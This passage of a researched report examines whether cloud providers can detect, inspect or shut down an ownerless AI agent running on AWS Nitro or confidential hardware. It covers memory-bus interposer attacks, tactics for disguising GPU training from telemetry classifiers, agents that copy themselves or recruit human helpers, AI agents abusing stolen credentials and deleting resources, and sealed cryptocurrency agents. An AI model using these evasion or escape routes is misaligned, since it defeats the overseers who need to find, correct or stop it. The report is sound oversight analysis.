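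The reviewers relied mainly on interviews and documents. Over several weeks of discussions and analysis, they interviewed several senior Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer. AWS showed them material on shared screens and let them read, but not copy, internal documents on one of its own systems. These documents covered the threats AWS had planned for, the components it had to trust, and how it deploys software.

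The review left out most of the parts that handle customers' data, including the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, and the cards' firmware and software. It also left out physical security and most of EC2's control plane. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and did not examine in depth how AWS had built any component.

The seven claims, with the main evidence that Redford and Kuan gave for each, were:

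1. **No employee can log in to a host.** The hosts provide no command line, and AWS has no emergency procedure that would open one.
2. **No administrative command can reach customer content.** Nor can any command weaken the content's protection or move it somewhere easier to read.
3. **No employee can read the disks inside a host or encrypted EBS volumes.** The disks inside a host are always encrypted, and operators cannot use any administrative command to expose their contents.
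4. **No employee can read encrypted data crossing the network.** Staff have no means of getting the keys or switching the encryption off.
5. **Every administrative command requires proof of identity and permission.** An operator receives a digital token that works only for particular machines and soon expires. Quotas limit how many machines a misused token could affect.
6. **AWS logs every use of these commands.** The log includes failed attempts, and AWS monitors it constantly for suspicious patterns.
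7. **Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.** No employee can put code directly on a host.

Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven security claims. In the English wording quoted by AWS (2023), they found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims". They thought a malicious insider could cause disruption similar to a small hardware failure, but could not read customers' data.

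AWS has overstated this result. Liguori wrote in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the review "validates" the seven statements, and in June 2026 Saidi wrote that outsiders had independently validated AWS's approach. But Redford and Kuan said they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them, or confirm that the system AWS built matched the design. The review is good evidence that AWS planned Nitro carefully to keep staff out, but much weaker evidence about the code running on any particular host.

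The reviewers also gave no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether voluntary or compelled. They reasoned partly from incentives, arguing that AWS employees have no reason to see customer data and that giving them access would work against the company's business goals. That is normally true of a bank's machine, but a suspected ownerless AI workload is one of the few cases in which AWS might want access.

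The review also predates the Isolation Engine by more than two years, but it was still the only outside review Wilson listed in 2026.

### How new software reaches a Nitro host

If hosts run only signed software, what matters is who can get software signed. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes the process:

1. Engineers write a design and then the code. At least one colleague reviews each change, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from a special review programme. Significant changes also go through security reviews by the EC2 team and a separate AWS security team.
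2. A central build service runs automatic quality and security checks, which engineers cannot bypass.
3. An automated pipeline builds the finished software and tests it. If a test fails, the process stops until someone fixes the problem.
4. The pipeline signs the software with a private key that is accessible only through the pipeline, and logs every use of the key.
5. A separate system sends the software out in waves, so that it reaches some data centres before others. If hosts start behaving abnormally, the system automatically restores the previous version.

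AWS can install a new hypervisor, or update a single Nitro Card, while customers' machines keep running. This helps security because AWS can fix a dangerous bug without waiting for thousands of customers to restart their machines.

If AWS wrote and signed a hypervisor with a function for reading memory, the same process could deliver it to the shell company's host while the agent was running, with the agent's instructions and passwords still in memory. The agent probably wouldn't notice. AWS says it never relaxes Nitro's protections during an update, but those protections would accept the new hypervisor because AWS had signed it.

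### Employees and the company

A dishonest engineer would find this route very difficult. They would have to get the new function past at least two reviewers and the automatic checks, and the pipeline would log the signature. Redford and Kuan concluded that even someone with an operator's or a developer's access could not introduce unauthorised functions this way.

Their conclusion doesn't cover an access function that AWS authorises. If AWS's executives decided to add one, the reviewers would be approving an official project, and the pipeline would sign the result like any other release. AWS also appoints the reviewers, writes the tests and sets the deployment policy, so it could change any rule that blocked it.

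Reading just one customer's machine would still be difficult. According to Redford and Kuan, the design prohibits giving a single machine its own software version or patch, and prohibits moving a customer's data to another machine or environment. AWS can reset a Nitro component to its original state and give it a new role, but it cannot simply move a component that is serving customers into another environment. An investigator therefore could not turn the shell company's host into one of AWS's debugging machines while the agent was still running on it.

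To get around these limits, AWS would have to either redesign its deployment system or send the new function to many hosts and use it on only one. Either way, many engineers would know about it, and one of them might object or talk to a journalist. Sending the function to many hosts would also create a new weakness on machines used by banks and hospitals, which is a large risk to take to read one suspicious machine.

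Giving itself access again would be easier for AWS to justify if it wanted to scan all its customers' machines permanently. Google's VM Threat Detection already reads customers' memory through the hypervisor, so the engineering is clearly possible. AWS would have to give up the claim that distinguishes Nitro from its competitors, but it would not need much new technology.

A provider could not regain access to a confidential virtual machine just by installing a new hypervisor, because AMD or Intel signs the software that keeps the hypervisor out. The provider would need to find a flaw in the protection. Researchers found one in 2026 and called it Fabricked. Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious cloud host could use it to read the memory of AMD confidential machines and forge their attestation reports. The attack required only software, and the researchers say AMD has released fixes.

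### What outside inspection would change

The Isolation Engine makes a secret change harder on Graviton5 hosts, because every request to read customer memory has to go through it. To add a memory-reading command to the rest of the hypervisor, AWS would also have to change the engine, and the existing proof of confidentiality would no longer hold for the new code. To make a proof succeed, AWS would have to rewrite the specification to allow the new access.

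At present, only AWS would be sure to see that rewrite. If AWS carries out the plan that Saidi announced and opens the engine's source code and proofs to third parties, they could read the actual code, which NCC Group did not do, and check whether it contained a way in. They could also rerun the proofs and look for exceptions in the specification. If they received every new version, they would have a chance to notice any access that AWS added to the engine's published code.

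Inspectors would still need evidence that AWS's hosts were running the code they had read. They could get it by building the software from the source code and comparing its fingerprint with one reported by a host. Saidi's announcement does not mention such a check. Even if AWS offered one, AWS's own hardware would produce the host's report, so a customer who distrusted the company would have reason to doubt it. A public list of every version that AWS signs would help, because AWS would have to list any version that gave it access to customer machines or risk someone discovering that it was unlisted.

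Opening the code would therefore make it harder for AWS to change the engine secretly, but AWS could still change it openly. Customers would also learn nothing from it about Nitro hosts that don't run the engine.

### Tampering with memory hardware

A provider also has physical access to the servers. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory encryption that confidential computing relies on. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and the memory.

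The attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. When a processor writes the same data to the same place twice, the encrypted result is identical, so an observer without the key can recognise repeated values and sometimes work out what they are. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a step back from Intel's earlier technology for personal computers, which had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte.

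The first attack, Battering RAM, came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham. It interfered with signals between the processor and memory to reach areas that should have been off limits. The second, WireTap, observed the encrypted data instead. The WireTap researchers said they had extracted the keys that Intel's older SGX technology uses for attestation (The Hacker News, 2025). eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* put the cost of the tools at roughly $1,000.

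Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Chuang and colleagues then extended the WireTap method to DDR5, which newer servers use, and called the new attack TEE.fail.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX attestation |
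| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation in Intel SGX and TDX; secrecy of keys inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine; a check that a workload was running under Nvidia's GPU protection |

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from parts hobbyists can buy second-hand.

Their most serious result was stealing an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could forge reports that made an unprotected computer look like a genuine TDX machine. If the shell company's key broker received such a report, it would find the signature valid and send the disk key to a machine that the provider could read.

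Nvidia's protection failed in a similar way. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran the work without any protection. They didn't have to break the GPU's own encryption, because the customer's checks didn't establish that the processor and the GPU were in the same protected system.

### Why a provider is well placed to do this

An outside thief would struggle to get into a guarded data centre. KU Leuven said an attacker might reach a server through, for example, maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack would leave no trace. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's core. That would be another obstacle for a thief, but a provider already controls the software on its hosts.

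These attacks would be less useful against an agent that was already running. Fitting hardware between a processor and its memory normally means switching the server off, which would destroy the confidential machine's memory and encryption key. The provider would have to fit the hardware beforehand and then get the suspect's machine to start on that server. Because the provider chooses which host runs each machine, it could adapt Rocha and Correia's trick of starting the machine on an unprotected host.

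The attacks are also better suited to stealing short secrets than to copying everything in memory. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one of a server's many memory channels, and they targeted cryptographic keys. An investigator might need only a key, since the right one would decrypt the agent's disk and logs.

None of the three studies attacked Nitro. Redford and Kuan excluded physical attackers from their review, so it doesn't show whether Nitro would resist them. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* treats the company's facilities and hardware as the starting point of its security. Customers therefore rely on AWS to keep intruders away from the servers and to refrain from attacking them itself. On any older Nitro host without memory encryption, someone watching the connection could read the data.

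### How the chip makers replied

AMD and Intel declined to treat the three attacks as failures of their products. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to mitigate TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It gave the KU Leuven team much the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research did not change the company's view that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report both companies' positions but give no reply from Nvidia.

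In December 2025, AMD did release updates for a different flaw that required physical access and could let an attacker run code on its secure processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that this flaw was out of scope too. A firmware update could fix that flaw, but Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. The interposer attacks will probably keep working until customers move to new hardware.

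The companies have a reasonable defence, because they had already published these limits and no security product covers everything. But an article carried by Wombatech (2025) criticised "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" among the companies that use these protections. Customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the provider, but the provider has physical access to the machines.

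Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors known to be in secure data centres, and some blockchain projects have begun to do this. This would stop a stranger from running a doctored server at home, but it wouldn't stop a cloud provider, whose own data centre would count as secure. The researchers advised users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

### What the contract promises

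AWS added a clause about Nitro to its Service Terms in May 2023, when it announced the NCC review, and the wording was the same three years later. In the terms, AWS states that there are "no technical means or APIs available to AWS personnel" to read, copy or change customers' content on a Nitro machine, or on an encrypted EBS volume attached to one. AWS also states that it always logs its staff's administrative access.

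The clause describes the current system and contains no express promise that AWS will never build a means of access. AWS would have to change the clause before building one, or it would be in breach.

Under its standard agreement, AWS can change the terms by posting a new version on its website, and customers accept the changes by continuing to use the service. The shell company could accept them by leaving its machine running, even if nobody read the notice. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function, with exceptions for emergencies and legal requirements, but it isn't clear whether the absence of operator access counts as a function.

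Most customers could recover little money if AWS broke its agreement with them. The agreement generally limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. For the shell company, that would be a year's rent on its GPU machine, or at most about $17,500. Large customers may have negotiated better terms. Losing the trust of banks and governments would probably hurt AWS more than a lawsuit by the shell company.

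The same agreement allows AWS to access customers' content when necessary to comply with the law or a binding government order. AWS must tell the customer about the order unless the law forbids it. In the Nitro clause, AWS says its staff currently have no means of access, but it has not promised to refuse if a government orders it to create one.

### Can a government order a provider to build access?

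Courts routinely order companies to hand over information they already have. The law is less settled on whether a court can also make a company write software to obtain information, and the best-known American attempt ended without resolving the question.

In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. The order required Apple to provide software that would remove this protection from that one phone. The FBI needed Apple's help because iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed.

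Apple objected that the court had no power to make it create a tool it considered dangerous. While that case was pending, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple bypass the passcode on another iPhone, in a drug case. He held that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law the government relied on in both cases, did not give him that power. In March the government said it had got into the first phone with outside help. It dropped that case, so no appeal court ruled on the question. Neither decision binds other courts.

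A Nitro host accepts only software that its maker has signed, which is also the feature of the iPhone that mattered to the FBI. AWS says it can answer legal demands only where it has the technical ability. A government could reply, as the US government did to Apple, that the company could create that ability. AWS could argue that its burden would be greater than Apple's, because its update system sends new software to many customers' hosts and cannot target a single machine. The San Bernardino phone also belonged to the attacker's employer, the county, which had agreed to the search, whereas an ownerless AI workload might have nobody who could agree to one.

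The British government has a more direct power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, it can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to maintain the ability to provide data, including by removing encryption that the company itself applied. The Act defines such companies broadly enough that a cloud provider could probably receive a notice.

In February 2025, newspapers reported that Britain had demanded access to encrypted iCloud backups that Apple could not read. Later that month, Apple stopped offering these backups to new users in the United Kingdom and said it had never built a back door. American officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but in October the press reported a new one limited to British users.

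A cloud provider could respond as Apple did, by withdrawing the protection in one country, and customers would see that happen. If the provider complied instead, customers might never find out, because the Act generally forbids companies from revealing that they have received a notice.

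## What can a provider learn and do about a machine it cannot read?

Even without changing its hosts, a provider knows a good deal about the shell company's machine, because it rents the machine out, connects it to the network, measures its use and pays for its electricity.

### What the provider's own records hold

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sorts providers' data by how widely providers collect it and how easily customers could falsify it. The paper is about enforcing rules on the training of very large AI models, but its categories also fit a single rented machine.

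| Record | What it might show about the shell company | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name, address, payment card and login times | A registered company with a working card | Often |
| Machine type and hours of use | One GPU machine, running day and night for months | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Steady activity, with no cluster attached | Only by changing how the work runs, probably making it slower |
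| Activity of the GPU's cores and memory, which only some providers collect | A pattern typical of a language model | Only by changing how the work runs, probably making it slower |
| Code, data and settings | Nothing, because providers do not normally collect them | Not applicable |

The provider's most reliable records are the least informative. The provider can be sure that it rented out a GPU for 4,000 hours, but many customers rent GPUs for that long. The name on the account would be more useful for identifying who is responsible, but giving a false name is much easier than falsifying the provider's billing records.

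The control plane can also record each request to start a machine, attach a disk or use an encryption key, along with the size of each disk. The provider's network carries the machine's traffic, so the provider can record which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends, even if encryption hides the contents. Providers already use records like these to check new customers, detect cryptocurrency mining and trace attacks.

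Control-plane records can be very useful when an agent misbehaves. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) described attacks in which AI agents used compromised service principals, the identities that software uses to log in to Microsoft's Azure. The agents explored customers' accounts, deleted resources and sought credentials. Exploring an account or deleting its resources requires requests to the control plane, which can log them no matter how well the processor protects memory. The shell company's agent gives the provider less to notice because it uses its own account and leaves other customers alone.

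The same records contain weak clues about whether anyone is in charge. For example, the last login with a password might have been eleven months ago, with no support cases or billing address changes since. But a well-run business that automates its cloud administration could leave the same record.

### Can a provider tell what a GPU is doing?

Researchers call this problem workload classification. The simplest method that Heim and colleagues described uses only billing data. For example, a customer who rents tens of thousands of connected AI chips is probably training a large model. To make finer distinctions, a provider could use measurements of chip activity to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs.

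They doubted that this would hold up in a commercial cloud. The researchers behind such datasets had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Their approach also begins by ignoring the vast majority of workloads, because they were interested only in very large ones, so it would miss the shell company's single GPU.

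Two studies from 2026 got much better results on small machines. Both try to distinguish training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, from inference, which means running a finished model, as an agent does when it works.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from each GPU once a second, including its power use, temperature and memory use. Their 1,404 runs on nine GPU models included training, inference, scientific calculations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier was right about whether a GPU was training a model 98.2% of the time, and it misclassified other work as training 3.06% of the time.

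The researchers then invented 20 families of disguise to fool the classifier, such as hiding a little training among a lot of inference. They did this over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each one. In the last round, the disguised programs could use a copy of the previous classifier. One tactic was to train only while that copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%, and otherwise do other work. The last round's tactics escaped the previous classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining, the classifier detected 43–87% of the disguises from that round that it had not seen before.

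Training is hard to hide completely because it uses more energy than inference on the same text. To learn from a piece of text, a model first processes it as it would in inference, then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change. The second stage takes about twice as much computation as the first. Spreading the extra energy use over a longer period can help disguise training, but it also slows the training down.

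Rahman and Tajdari warned that their results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings, which come from Nvidia's management software. They assumed that a cloud customer does not control the host's system software. But when a provider connects a GPU directly to a customer's machine, the customer's operating system runs the GPU's driver, so the provider may need another source of readings.

A provider could measure the electricity the machine draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier used only the current to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained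 on. Training stood out because power dips briefly and deeply each time the model updates its weights.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three, which caught at least 99% of attempts for three of the four. The fourth disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and so makes shorter updates. The classifier caught 48–88% of those attempts, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the power dip.

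The researchers had in mind an outside inspector, who would need permission to attach a sensor. A cloud provider owns the building and could attach sensors itself. However, the method has been tried on only one GPU and would need far faster measurements than ordinary server monitoring provides. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers kept only one reading in every 256, but that still left about 39,000 readings a second. Memory encryption doesn't hide how much electricity a GPU uses, so the method might also work on confidential machines, though neither study reports a test in confidential mode.

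None of this would identify an ownerless agent. Even a perfect classifier, like a memory scan, would detect only inference and sometimes training, which ordinary customers also run.

A provider could instead look for unusual amounts of inference. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) considered this as a way to catch people misusing AI, for example to search code for security flaws, but were unsure whether such misuse would take enough computing power to stand out. They thought it more promising to combine signals, such as a sudden rise in computing and a separate warning about dangerous content, but said nobody had yet studied in depth whether monitoring at this level was feasible. An agent that keeps one GPU steadily busy would produce no sudden rise.

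Physical measurements can also reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals, and others that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active. A provider that used such methods would be reading customer content. AWS would find it hard to use them and still tell customers that it has no technical means of reading their content.

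### How Microsoft investigated without reading content

In 2025 Microsoft investigated a customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, under a rule that investigators would not look at the ministry's data. Employees and the public had raised concerns about how the Israeli military was using Microsoft's technology in Gaza.

In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that a first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. For the review, Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, with help from an outside firm.

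On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a much more specific allegation. According to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and nine days later the company opened a second review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

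Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the interim result on 25 September. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators never accessed the ministry's content and instead used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Information in these records about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting". Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

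The records could show how much storage the customer used and where, but presumably not that the files were recordings of phone calls. The Guardian's sources provided that information. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had determined its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, a stronger claim than Smith made. Microsoft acted because its records matched a detailed account from people who knew what the files were.

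Both reviews drew on Microsoft's internal documents, but only the one with a precise allegation to check found a problem. Smith acknowledged this by thanking the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft may have been technically able to read some of the files, but because it kept those commitments, its investigators were in much the same position as AWS's would be with a Nitro machine.

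Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review* reports that the inquiry ended in June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged. Microsoft promised employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reports that the company also said it would strengthen its reviews before signing contracts related to national security. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* says the company updates its assessments when conditions change. Repeated checks would help with abandoned agents, since a firm may have a director when it opens an account and none a year later.

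An investigation of the shell company would have less evidence to work with. A defence ministry negotiates contracts and talks to Microsoft's staff, who write emails about what it wants. The shell company probably signed up through a web page. It has no employees who might talk to a journalist, so a tip would have to come from somebody outside, such as a victim, a bank or a freelancer hired by the agent. Microsoft also knew throughout who its customer was and could discuss its decision with the ministry, whereas the shell company's provider would still be trying to find out whether there was a person to contact.

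### The same machine on three designs

If the provider does receive a tip about the shell company's machine, what it can find out depends partly on the host's design. The table compares an older host with a readable hypervisor, a Nitro host, and a confidential machine whose disk key the customer keeps outside the provider's systems. The answers are inferences from how each design works, not test results.

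| Question | Readable hypervisor | Nitro | Confidential machine, customer-held key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a model running? | Very likely to find out, by scanning memory for a model server and an agent harness | Can make a good guess from the machine type, hours and power use | Can make much the same guess as on Nitro |
| Are its weights stolen? | Perhaps, if the model's developer supplies something to compare them with | Only with outside help, or if the customer also stored a readable copy | Only with outside help |
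| Is it copying itself? | Memory may contain the commands and the addresses of the copies | Network and account records may show large transfers or new machines | Same records as on Nitro |
| Does anyone answer for it? | Memory holds clues, such as the date of the last human instruction | Account records and contact with the customer | Same as Nitro, plus whatever the provider can learn about who runs the key server |

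The provider loses most on the second question. The shell company's model is open-weight, but suppose it were a secret one stolen from a developer. With a readable hypervisor, the provider could search memory and unencrypted disks for pieces of the developer's file. This search might still fail, because most of the weights would be in GPU memory and a compressed copy would no longer match. On Nitro, the provider might still find a readable copy in a storage service. If the customer encrypted everything with its own key, the provider could only compare records with the developer. If 140 GB left the developer's network at the same time as 140 GB entered the shell company's machine, that would be strong evidence of theft.

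Copying is easier to detect from outside, provided the agent sends its weights to the new machine. But if the model is open-weight, the new machine can download it from a public website, as many new machines do every day. The agent then needs to send only its harness, instructions and notes, which might be smaller than a photograph. The provider would have a better chance of noticing a copy if the agent used the same account to rent the second machine.

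The last question is where the designs differ least, because the provider would have to contact the customer under all three designs. A customer-held key adds a small clue, since somebody must have set up the key server, but that server could be another rented machine that the agent maintains.

### How false alarms multiply

Without a tip, the provider would have to search all its machines, and being unable to scan their memory would matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a million machines and exactly one runs an ownerless AI workload. Suppose also that an automated test based on billing, network and power data always catches that machine and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

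If one of a provider's million machines runs an ownerless AI workload, a test that catches it but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 1,001 machines. The chance that any particular flagged machine is the right one is therefore about 1 in 1,001.

If the hypervisor could read customer memory, the provider could scan those 1,001 machines as a second test. If the scan also always caught the real one and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, staff would have about 11 customers to investigate. At four hours each, that would take about 44 hours. Without the second test, investigating all 1,001 would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person.

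Both error rates are probably too optimistic. At the 3.06% rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the first test would wrongly flag about 30,600 machines, and they were detecting training, which has a physical signature that ownerlessness lacks. The second test, the memory scan, would also help little if it made the same mistakes as the first. If both tests looked for a long absence of human activity, a highly automated business would fail both, and the scan would clear few of the machines that the first test had flagged.

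Searching only GPU machines would reduce false alarms, but it would miss any agent that uses a model hosted elsewhere. A good tip helps far more. If a victim's records narrowed the search to 20 machines, one of which was running an ownerless agent, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would probably flag only that machine.

### From contacting the customer to termination

A provider can take all the usual steps against a suspicious machine without reading its contents. The steps differ in how much they harm an innocent customer and how much evidence they leave.

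Contacting the customer does the least harm. Heim and colleagues compare it to a bank asking a client to explain a suspicious transaction. An AI agent could answer an email itself, so the provider might ask for identity documents or a meeting with a director. Banks sometimes investigate a company's "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control it. Such checks take time and could alert the agent.

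Isolation means cutting the machine off from the network while it keeps running. The control plane can do this on all three designs. Isolation stops the agent from attacking others, sending out copies or reaching a model on another machine, and it preserves what is in memory. But an agent with full control of its machine could still erase the disk, so a provider that wants evidence should copy the disk first. For an innocent business, isolation could be as damaging as a shutdown, because its customers could no longer reach it.

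"Suspension" can mean suspending the account or pausing the machine. Suspending the account stops the customer from making new requests, such as renting another machine, and may also stop machines already running. Pausing the machine would preserve evidence better. In principle, the hypervisor could freeze the agent before it had time to delete anything. The memory would remain intact for as long as the host had power, even if the provider couldn't read it. The provider would have to keep an expensive GPU idle while the machine was paused.

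The provider can also preserve the disk by copying its encrypted blocks, which does not require the key. Whether anyone can ever read the copy depends on who holds the key:

- If the key is in the provider's own key service, a court might order the provider to use it, though AWS disputes that it could comply. The provider should also prevent the account from deleting the key.
- If the key is on the customer's equipment, somebody has to find that equipment while it still works.
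- If the customer's operating system encrypted the disk itself, the only remaining copy of the key may be in the machine's memory. Stopping the machine would then make the preserved disk permanently unreadable.

Termination shuts the machine down permanently and destroys everything in main memory and GPU memory, including the agent's recent text, any passwords it had not saved, and perhaps the addresses of its other copies. Data on disks inside the host is usually lost too, and a network disk may be deleted if the customer chose that setting. The provider still has the account, billing and network records, and any copies of the disk it has already made.

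On Nitro or a confidential machine, the provider cannot read the evidence in memory, but somebody else might be able to. If the founder of a dissolved firm came forward with the machine's password, they could log in and show investigators what the agent had been doing, as long as the machine still existed. A provider that has already isolated the machine therefore has little reason to hurry to delete it.

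### Is shutting it down the easy part?

One view is that once a provider has identified the machine, the problem is nearly solved. The provider controls the hardware and can cut off any account, a measure Heim and colleagues rated highly feasible and already common. An agent that depends on one provider can lose everything at once. The provider also has commercial reasons to act, since few companies would want to be known for hosting an AI system that nobody controls, and banks and card companies could refuse its payments. Microsoft disabled services used by a national defence ministry, so a shell company is unlikely to be too powerful to cut off.

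The main doubt is whether the provider has the right to act. Microsoft could point to a rule against mass surveillance, but the shell company pays its bills and attacks nobody, and no general law forbids letting an AI system run on a rented computer. Some legal scholars argue that an AI system could even control a limited liability company with no human members, in which case the account might belong to a valid legal entity. Many contracts let a provider end the service after giving notice, without proving that the customer did anything wrong, but a month's notice would give the agent time to move.

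American constitutional law is more of an obstacle to reading the machine than to stopping it. *Compute Monitoring*, a note published by the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that compelling a provider to give the government access to a user's data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if the user has protected the data with encryption and confidential computing. It also argues that forcing a provider to build a back door would violate the First Amendment, as compelled speech. Those protections limit the government, so they would not normally prevent a provider from deciding for itself to stop serving a customer. If the workload were ownerless, a search might violate nobody's privacy, but the government could not be sure of that before searching.

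People who cooperate with the AI are a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists recruiting human assistance among the ways an AI system might acquire resources without permission. A person might open the account for a fee, pass the identity check and answer the provider's questions with text the agent wrote. The agent is no longer ownerless if that person takes responsibility for it. If they only relay messages, there is still no one directing the agent, but the provider's best test gives the wrong result. The helper cannot stop the provider from terminating the machine, but can dispute the decision and open another account elsewhere.

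Providers can cut off an account much more easily than they can cut off a model. Heim and colleagues considered whether a provider could withdraw service from a particular model, such as a worm-like AI system, wherever it was running. They concluded that this was not possible at the time without seeing customers' code or data. So if the agent has a second copy under another company's name, closing the first account leaves that copy running. Terminating the first machine may also erase the list of copies that would have led the provider to the second, since the list may have been in that machine's memory. The provider has no control over copies at other providers.

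## Have people run AI agents in hardware that no owner can enter?

Several groups have openly run AI agents in protected hardware since October 2024. Most work in cryptocurrency, where people send money to software and want proof that its author cannot take it. They let the agents hold passwords and keys that no human had seen. None of the best-documented agents was ownerless, because each had known creators and somebody could still have switched it off.

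### An agent with its own X account

The AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a team at the blockchain research firm Flashbots, built an agent called Tee Hee. Nous Research dates it to 29 October 2024. The agent posted on the social network X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together).

The team wanted to improve on Truth Terminal, an earlier chatbot on X that had obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. A person had to copy and post the chatbot's words, so followers couldn't tell whether its creator, Andy Ayrey, had changed them. Nobody could verify a promise not to interfere either. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* points out that people cannot deliberately forget a password.

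The agent Tee Hee ran in a TDX machine with no remote login. Software inside the machine created the private key to the agent's wallet and new passwords for its email and X accounts. The machine also held the agent's memory and harness. Anyone could compare the published code with the machine's attestation report, which included the name of the X account.

The language model ran outside the sealed machine. Tee Hee sent its requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to models run by various companies, and the team relied on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Someone at one of those companies could have changed the model's answers, and the sealed machine would still have passed attestation.

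The seal also lasted only seven days, after which the machine revealed the account passwords to the team. Even before then, the team could "simply pull the power plug" on the only machine running the agent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) credited the experiment with showing economic self-sustainability, but the builders described no income and no payments by the agent for its server, so they presumably paid for it themselves.

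### Agents that had to earn their keep

Spore.fun, launched on 25 December 2024, came closer to a self-supporting agent. Marvin Tong built it with the team at Phala Network, which rents out protected computers for payment in cryptocurrency. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly to speculate. If the agent's coins reached a total value of $500,000, it could produce offspring with slightly different settings. If they didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent had to shut down and its remaining money went to a shared fund.

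For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' blockchain transactions and interviewed core developers. They reported that each agent's X login and wallet key were inside Phala's protected hardware, where the language model also ran. Each agent was meant to pay the rent from its own funds.

The experiment produced five generations of agents. All 13 of the original agent's descendants were gone by May 2025, but the original was still running on 18 May, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

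Much of the trouble came from "snipers", the traders and automated programs that watched the parents' wallets. When a parent launched a coin for a new agent, the snipers immediately bought the first coins, leaving little for ordinary buyers. The developers changed the launch procedure twice to protect later generations, although the project's rules said that humans should only watch. Hu and Rong asked whether agents that needed this much help were really living in the wild.

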